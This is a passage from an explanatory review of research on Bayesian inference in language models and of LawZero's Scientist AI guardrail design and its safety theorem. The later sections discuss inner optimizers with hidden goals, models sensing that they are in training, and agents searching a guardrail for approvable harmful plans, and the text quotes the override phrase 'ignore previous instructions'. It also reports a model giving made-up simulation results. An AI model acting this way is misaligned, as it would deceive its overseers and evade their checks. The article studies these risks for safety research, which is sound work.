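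Samanta and colleagues also found that better inference about a hidden quantity did not reliably improve predictions. Larger models were better at inferring a film viewer's type from a series of ratings, but they still had trouble using this to predict the viewer's next rating. In simulated medical triage, models tended to shift their ratings of moderately urgent cases toward the extremes. They also judged urgency less well when they talked with the patient than when they only read the same evidence.

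### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the customer preferred. There were 624 possible customers, each with different preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, so a program could compute the exact posterior. This program's accuracy rose from 58 per cent after the first round to 81 per cent after the fifth. Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round. The best of them, Llama 3 70B, reached 58 per cent, and human volunteers reached 47 per cent.

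Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of each of three smaller models. One version learned from an assistant that always recommended the customer's favorite flight, and the other from the Bayesian program, whose recommendations were often wrong in the early rounds.

| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After training on correct choices | After training on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
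| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian's guesses, although some were wrong, than from the correct choices. With unlimited training data, the correct choices should work just as well, because the posterior predictive also has the lowest log loss on them. With limited data, though, a correct choice in the first round depends mostly on preferences that the assistant couldn't have known. The Bayesian's guess depends only on the evidence, so it is probably a less noisy training signal. The training also improved performance on hotel bookings and online shopping, even though the models had seen no examples of either.

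Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined whether these models had learned only to copy the outputs. Using simple linear functions, they recovered approximate posteriors over the customer's preferences from the internal activity of the fine-tuned Gemma models. These were closer to the exact posterior in the model trained on the Bayesian program's guesses than in the model trained on correct choices. Transplanting them from the first model into the second made the second's recommendations more Bayesian, though still less so than the first's. The models' mistakes also differed. When the first model disagreed with the program, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the program's second choice and 17 per cent to its last, compared with 48 and 26 per cent for the second model.

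This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a language model something like Bayesian inference about a few hidden preferences. The fine-tuning required a program that could already compute the right answers, and nobody has such a program for judging the safety of a new chemical plant.

### Models that reason before they answer

In most of these tests, the models had to answer immediately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared immediate answers with answers given after long reasoning, and included newer models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6.

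Filbry and colleagues first checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. Someone who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that can return at most 1. A set of bets that is certain to lose money is called a Dutch book. The researchers asked models about related future events, such as a film's review score. When they asked in separate conversations, almost every model broke each of the rules they tested in more than half the scenarios. When they asked within a single conversation, the share of violations fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 made only one error in 30 scenarios.

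A guardrail might well evaluate each action in a new conversation, where the inconsistency was greatest. It could then assign a lower probability of harm to a plan than to one of its steps.

Filbry and colleagues tested how well language models update probabilities, using invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt supplied the prior and the exact probabilities needed to interpret each result. When the models answered without reasoning, the probability they gave to the correct class after six experiments was on average more than 30 percentage points lower than the probability given by an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, their posteriors were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B performed as well as the Bayesian. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

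A harder version required an integral with no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and it reported made-up results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again performed as well as the exact Bayesian.

These models can therefore apply Bayes' rule when given the theories, the prior and the likelihoods. The experiment did not test whether they can think of the right theory and give it a sensible prior, which are the hardest parts for a predictor of harm. It also provides little evidence about implicit inference, since a person can work out a posterior on paper without having Bayesian intuitions.

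When reasoning models have to form their own beliefs, they may update too strongly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compares how far models' beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. In the usual version of this test, movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). A belief that goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back has moved by 0.18 without reducing uncertainty. A Bayesian's beliefs can sometimes do this, but on average their movement must equal the reduction in uncertainty. The models' beliefs moved too much, which means they overreacted to new data. The models chose experiments that agreed well with their stated beliefs, so the overreaction was not just emphatic wording.

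This agreement between words and actions must be checked separately because, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out, a decision maker can sincerely hold inconsistent beliefs.

### Does consistency bring calibration?

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a probability of 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time. A forecaster can pass the martingale test and still be badly calibrated, for example by giving rain in the Sahara a probability of 90 per cent every day and never revising it.

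*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between consistency and calibration in language models. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in its context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as the model's underlying belief. But on a set of common-sense questions, answers based on these probabilities were right only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when the model answered once in the normal way. The model may simply have been copying its early answers.

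Starting the sequence with five separately sampled answers reduced the drift and restored the accuracy. Calibration improved on a set of exam questions, where the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.18 to 0.13, but worsened on the common-sense questions, where the gap rose from 0.13 to 0.20.

Another difficulty is that a model that reasons at length can end a single attempt much more certain than its average over many attempts would justify. Suppose it concludes A in 70 of 100 attempts at a question and B in the other 30, and is nearly certain of its conclusion each time. It may then give A a probability of 0.99 at the end of one attempt, while the average over attempts is about 0.70. Relying on one attempt has the same problem as relying on a single draw from the posterior, and the remedy is again to average over many.

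Reinforcement learning can undermine that remedy. With a penalty for diverging from the original model, the best possible policy, as Fan derives, is

P(answer) ∝ P(answer under the original model) × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This looks like Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, but a reward takes the place of the likelihood. Suppose that A is right in 70 per cent of questions of a certain kind, that the original model gives it a probability of 0.70, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With β = 0.1, the best policy answers A more than 99 per cent of the time. That is sensible for getting answers right, but the probability of the answer no longer indicates the chance that it is right, even after averaging over many attempts.

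The result depends on what the training rewards. If the model must state a probability and log loss determines its reward, its best policy is to state 0.70. Fan's formula also describes an exact optimum that practical algorithms only approximate, so the loss of calibration in any particular model has to be measured.

### A posterior over what people write

Even a perfect text predictor would not give the probability that a claim is true, because it is trained to predict what a writer will write next. Its posterior is therefore over the processes that produce text.

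Suppose 10 per cent of inspected valves are cracked, but companies omit most cracks from their public reports, so only 2 per cent of the reports mention one. A perfect predictor completing the sentence "The inspector found that the valve was" in such a report gives "cracked" a probability of 0.02. More reports of the same kind will only reinforce that estimate. If the same sentence appeared in a private repair log, the predictor might give "cracked" a probability of 0.10. The prediction depends on who seems to be writing, and the valve's condition affects it only through what they write.

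A bias toward likely text can affect a model's answers even when a question has a single right answer. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* considers a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Only one decoding is correct, so it should not matter how common the decoded sentence is. But suppose a model's imperfect grasp of the cipher gives a wrong decoding one thousandth of the likelihood of the correct one. If the wrong sentence is 10,000 times as common in ordinary writing, Bayes' rule makes it 10 times as probable as the correct one.

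Training after pretraining changes what a model is optimized for, but the new target is not necessarily the truth. Rewarding answers that people prefer moves a model toward what its raters find convincing. Rewarding correct answers works where somebody can check them, as in arithmetic, but nobody can yet check an answer about the long-term effects of a new drug. Bengio and colleagues propose marking reports and facts differently in the training data, to try to get the probability that a claim is true instead of the probability that someone would write it.

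## Is a network trained towards the posterior safe before it gets there?

Labeling reports and facts is one part of the Scientist AI design, which Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper. Several of them work at LawZero, a non-profit research organization that Bengio launched in June 2025. They argue that training would bring a network close to the Bayesian posterior and would be unlikely to produce a dangerous one along the way. The second claim matters because no network that people use will match the posterior exactly.

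### From documents to probabilities

The design starts with the labeling step, which the paper calls epistemic contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems all count as facts. Every record has to be a statement that is either true or false, so "Hello!" would have to be recorded as something like "Yoshua said hello." Bengio and colleagues list what this step has to achieve but give no algorithm for it.

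A network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability of one statement given others. A second network, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that could account for the records. Suppose the records include a maintenance report that a valve is sound. The Explainer must propose "the valve is sound" and might also propose "the company leaves cracks out of its reports". The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the statements explain the data. This trains the Predictor on factual statements in fields where the data are almost all claims.

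After training, the Predictor can answer a question immediately or average over the Explainer's proposals. If somebody asks whether a pump will fail this week, the Explainer might propose that its valve is cracked. If the Predictor puts the probability of a crack at 0.1, and the probability of failure at 0.5 with a crack and 0.02 without one, the average is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.068. People can read the proposed statements along with the answer.

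Ordinary code around the Predictor controls whether each answer is released. It queries the Predictor for how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The Predictor is therefore its own guardrail, so a single flaw could cause it both to produce a harmful answer and to underestimate the risk of releasing it.

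### Training that ignores consequences

The design also requires that the actual or expected effects of people using the Predictor's answers must not influence the training objective, the rule for updating the weights or the choice of which saved version to keep. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. The Predictor may learn to forecast that a published warning would cause a panic, but training can't favor it for causing or preventing one.

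This rule also restricts how a developer chooses between versions of the Predictor. Suppose a developer has saved two versions and finds after a month of use that one made better forecasts. Keeping that version for this reason would break the rule, because its forecasts may have come true partly by influencing people. The developer can add the month's events to a new dataset and train again without breaking the rule. But redesigning the system after seeing which version customers preferred would still let the consequences of its predictions shape it, only more slowly.

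The paper also gives a mathematical definition, based on swapping possible futures that the prior treats alike. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and a published forecast of "up" makes "up" more likely. A predictor could steer the number to 5 by forecasting "up" below 5 and "down" above it. Swapping up and down turns this into steering toward −5. A consequence-invariant predictor must give mirror-image forecasts on the two sides of zero, so it can't favor 5 over −5.

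It could still steer the number toward zero, because that strategy stays the same when positive and negative are swapped. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they have not worked out how much protection the definition gives when the world has fewer symmetries. They prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant, but a partly trained network generally won't be, because its errors will be lopsided. They therefore require the property only of the training process, and they concede that the property is hard to verify from a system's behavior.

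### The accuracy argument

The training objective, J, must be zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise, so the posterior is its only global minimum. As computation grows, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues want to show that confident errors become rare as it does.

For a small number ρ, an answer is a confident error if it is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior predictive is more than ρ away from the same end. In the button example, a network that never found theory C estimated the risk of a fourth press at 0.034, while the posterior predictive was 0.10. With ρ = 0.08 this is a confident error, because 0.034 is below 0.04 and 0.10 is above 0.08. A Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of its answers in use that are confident errors shrinks to zero as training continues.

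In any confident error, the Predictor and the posterior differ by more than ρ/2. Assumption 4.13 of the paper is that δ and the share of questions on which the two differ by more than δ both shrink to zero during training. Once δ is below ρ/2, those questions include every one with a confident error, which proves that confident errors become rare too.

Nearly all of the argument's content is in its assumption that training converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask. The proof adds only that a predictor close to the posterior is seldom confidently wrong about it. The requirement on J doesn't guarantee convergence, because training can get stuck far from the minimum even when it is unique, the network may have no setting of its weights that matches the posterior, and a good fit on training questions may not carry over to other questions. Approximate inference is also NP-hard,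 which is another reason to doubt that convergence would be fast on every kind of question. The assumption doesn't include a rate of convergence, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop training.

The remaining error is computational uncertainty, which more computation could reduce. Bengio and colleagues point out that it applies even to harms nobody could observe, because the prior and the data determine whether the statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 1 per cent" is true. A guardrail can allow for this error with a safety margin. If the limit on risk is 0.06 and the Predictor's error is at most 0.02, the guardrail should approve only actions with an estimated risk below 0.04.

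The margin works only if the bound on the error is right. The network that missed theory C would pass this test with its estimate of 0.034, although the posterior risk was 0.10, an error of about 0.07. The paper leaves measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

The accuracy argument also holds only if factual statements mean what they appear to mean. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing this by asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something someone reported, by rephrasing and translating the question, and by checking that the answers don't contradict each other. They have not published results from such tests.

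### What counts as a dangerous Predictor

The trained system becomes safe in the limit if the Predictor converges to the posterior and a guardrail that used the exact posterior would be safe. The paper includes this result as a fallback. Its main theorem covers every step of training, including those where the Predictor is still far from the posterior.

The theorem measures harm in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. A designer specifies a harmful event and the largest acceptable increase in its log-odds, compared with a system that never answers. If the risk would otherwise be 1 per cent, an allowance of 0.1 lets it rise to about 1.1 per cent. A Predictor is dangerous if, according to the exact posterior, using it with its guardrail in place would raise the risk by more than the allowance over the whole period of use.

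Even a guardrail based on the exact posterior could fail this standard, because small risks add up. Suppose the guardrail permits releases that each raise the log-odds of a disaster by just under 0.001. If the effects add, 10,000 releases would raise a risk of one in a million to about 2 per cent. Sharing a total allowance of 0.1 equally among the releases would leave 0.00001 for each, and it seems unlikely that a network could estimate such small changes reliably. Bengio and colleagues assume that the exact posterior meets the standard, and say that designers would have to check this for each harm and each use.

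### The safety theorem

A training run starts from random weights and takes random steps, so it could produce many different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues sort these Predictors into narrow bands by their value of J. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, but they make errors on different questions.

R_shell describes the Predictors before training. For each band, take the fraction of randomly initialized Predictors in that band that are dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad describes the effect of training. It is a number large enough that, in every band and at every step, training multiplies the dangerous fraction by no more than C_bad. The theorem is then

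P(training has produced a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose that before training, at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in each band, and that training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad = 200. The dangerous fraction in each band is then at most 200 in a million, or one in 5,000. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most one in 5,000. If C_bad were a million, the theorem would give a limit of 1, which holds for any probability.

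The calculation is correct, but its usefulness depends on the two numbers, and nobody has estimated either for a real network. Some steps of the argument are much better supported than others.

| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| The posterior is the only minimum of the objective | Required of the design |
| Training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on questions in use | Assumed |
| Confident errors become rare | Proved from that assumption |
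| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior is safe over the whole period of use | Assumed |
| R_shell is small | Argued informally, with a proof for an idealized geometry |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the lack of any signal about consequences |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |

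### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

R_shell may be small because some harms require many errors that fit together. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to approve 100 harmful messages to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10^(−20,000) of the band would make all 10,000.

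Bengio and colleagues warn that the 1 per cent is invented and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the conclusion depends heavily on near-independence. A network that has wrongly learned that messages in a friendly tone are harmless could approve all 10,000 messages. If one Predictor in a thousand has a flaw like this, R_shell is at least 0.001, and a C_bad of 1,000 is enough to make the limit useless.

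An appendix to the paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. In the simplest case, a Predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space of many dimensions, only a few of which matter for the harm. If 10 of 1,000 dimensions matter, an average of 1 per cent of the squared error falls in those 10, and the chance that 10 per cent or more falls there is less than 10^(−31). But if the errors effectively vary in only 20 dimensions and 10 of those matter, that chance is above 99.9 per cent.

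Real networks probably fall somewhere between these cases, and it isn't clear where. The argument takes the number of dimensions to be roughly the astronomically large number of possible questions. A network has far fewer weights and uses the same ones to answer many questions, so its errors tend to occur together. Mingard and colleagues also found that small networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, so an error that follows a simple rule, such as "friendly messages are harmless", may be less rare than the argument implies. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful errors can stop being rare if they lie along directions in which networks vary easily.

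The argument for a small C_bad is that training has no information about which Predictors would cause harm, so it could favor harmful ones only by accident. This seems reasonable for a Predictor that pursues a hidden plan, but weaker for errors that share an ordinary cause. For example, a network with limited computing power may underestimate the probability of theories that take a lot of computation to use. If only those theories predict a particular disaster, training could favor Predictors that overlook it, even without any information about consequences.

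Experiments could partly test both factors. Researchers could look for dangerous Predictors within a narrow band, and finding many would show that R_shell is not small. They could also check whether gradients or other quantities that influence training help identify a stand-in set of dangerous Predictors. Finding nothing would prove much less. Untrained networks almost never have a loss as low as trained ones, so researchers can't simply sample random networks to measure R_shell at the low losses where it matters most.

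### Could a goal form inside the network?

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training might produce an inner optimizer, a part of the network that pursues its own goal. This could happen even if training rewards only accuracy. The inner optimizer might give accurate answers until it had a chance to influence something important.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem applies whatever causes the errors. The errors have to form a pattern that allows the harm, and such patterns should be rare at every level of loss. The Predictor also has no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. The exact posterior can include theories about malicious agents without being one, just as a historian can describe a fraud without committing it. If such a theory became probable, it would raise the estimated risk, and people could find it by asking the Predictor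 to explain its data.

An inner optimizer is still the clearest example of a single cause that could coordinate thousands of errors. It wouldn't need to store a separate error for each question, because it could work out which answer served its goal each time. The argument then depends only on C_bad and the rarity of inner optimizers. Networks trained to predict text learn to model people with goals, and only experiments can show whether labeling sources prevents one of these models from taking over the Predictor's own answers.

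A hidden goal would be more dangerous if a network could tell when it was in training. In a published experiment, LawZero researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models while the models read a particular sentence. They either switched off parts of the activity, as developers sometimes do in training, or added random noise. The models could easily identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two disturbances apart. The researchers suggest that this might give a model a clue that it is in training, but the experiment doesn't show that any model uses such a clue.

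A related objection is that the Predictor may encode information that it can't express in language. If the information that a plan is dangerous appears only in the Predictor's internal activity, neither its answers nor the Explainer's statements will reveal the danger. The Predictor could still meet the definition of epistemic caution, which covers only answers. Bengio and colleagues think their design helps when the information can be expressed in language, because the Explainer's statements affect the prediction and training penalizes explanations that don't support their conclusions. They also argue that the theorem doesn't require fully solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a system that exploited hidden information would still have to make coordinated errors.

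### An agent that looks for mistakes

The accuracy argument concerns the share of questions on which the Predictor is confidently wrong, but even very rare errors can be easy to find by searching for them. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. An agent that submitted a million such plans at random would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved, and with ten million it would almost certainly succeed. An agent that learned from each rejection could need far fewer attempts.

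Assumption 4.13 formally covers this case, since it refers to whatever questions the Predictor receives in use. But this makes the assumption much harder to satisfy, because an agent can adapt to the finished Predictor and concentrate on the questions where it is least accurate. Training would have to make the Predictor accurate on those questions too.

Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions from their guarantees. They expect labeling sources to give some protection, because the Predictor would process a document containing "ignore previous instructions" as a record of what somebody wrote, not as a command. This could help against hidden commands, but it doesn't help against a plan whose danger the Predictor underestimates. A guardrail that became stricter where the Predictor's estimated error was high could also help, because to get past it an agent would have to find questions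 on which both the answer and the error estimate were wrong.

The theorem covers a single Predictor and its guardrail. A company could combine the Predictor with other software to build an agent. The paper leaves the safety of such agents and of interacting Predictors to later work.

### Harms that need only one mistake

The theorem is designed for disasters that require a long series of errors, such as a system gradually escaping human control. Many serious accidents require only one error, as when an operator asks whether it is safe to open a valve and a wrong answer can cause an explosion. If 1 per cent of Predictors in a band would make that error, R_shell is 0.01, and the theorem guarantees nothing once C_bad reaches 100.

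Bengio and colleagues say the theorem doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. For those mistakes, they rely on the accuracy argument, wide safety margins and letting the Predictor withhold an answer. The theorem therefore addresses the fear that a Predictor might scheme, but it is much less useful for a chemical plant, where the main fear is that the Predictor might be wrong. They also say that cases where withholding an answer is itself risky need a separate analysis.

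### When the posterior itself is wrong

Danger is defined by the exact posterior, so a Predictor that reproduces a mistaken posterior counts as safe. Suppose the data contain no sign that a new chemical is toxic, and the posterior gives harm a probability of one in a million. A Predictor that matches this posterior will approve the chemical, even if it is in fact lethal. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not guarantee that the posterior gives real dangers a high probability.

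Bengio and colleagues explicitly require the prior to allow at least one correct causal model, and they defend this by pointing out that the models can include computer code of any length. They also require future events to follow the same mechanisms as past ones. Neither requirement ensures that a finite dataset contains enough evidence about a particular danger.

Sceptics also have reason to doubt that averaging over a posterior of networks brings much safety, because the networks may share a flaw. If nearly all the networks that fit the data have learned to look for red tags instead of cracks, their average will miss an untagged crack too.

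Scientist AI is meant to approximate a posterior over causal models of the world, which could treat "the valve is cracked" and "the valve has a tag" as separate possibilities from the start. This is an advantage if the Predictor comes close to that posterior. But the Predictor and the Explainer are both neural networks. If both recognize tags more easily than cracks, the Explainer may never propose the right hypothesis, and the Predictor may give it too little weight. Averaging over more of the Explainer's proposals wouldn't reveal the omission.

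### What LawZero has built

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page described the aims of Scientist AI and listed three papers: the study of disturbed activity in language models, a non-technical overview of the design, and the 2025 proposal. None of the three reports results from a trained Predictor. The page omitted the 2026 paper, so it is incomplete, and LawZero may have built more than it has published.

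LawZero's funding has grown quickly. It started with about US$30 million from donors and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article in the Canadian magazine Be Giant, gives the initial sum as $40 million, which is probably the same amount in Canadian dollars. In February 2026, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation in a joint declaration (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

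On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. LawZero's wording makes that figure a maximum, although the news site BetaKit reported in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) that LawZero had "secured" the full amount. LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up computing facilities in Canada with the data center companies Hypertec and 5C.

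Training the Predictor from scratch, as the paper plans, will take a lot of computing power. Bengio and colleagues argue that training on labeled statements loses no information, since the Predictor could still recover the next word of a text by estimating the probability of statements about how the text continues. Nobody has shown that such a system can match the abilities of current language models with similar computing power.

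Press coverage has mostly described the plan. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented the paper as a "formal safety case" for a system that would watch and block other AI models. Outsiders can examine the argument, but without a public Predictor they can't measure how often the system is confidently wrong. A cheaper first test would be to fine-tune an existing language model on labeled statements with the new objective. Bengio and colleagues say this could provide evidence about whether the approach improves safety and accuracy, although the resulting model would not meet the conditions of their safety argument.
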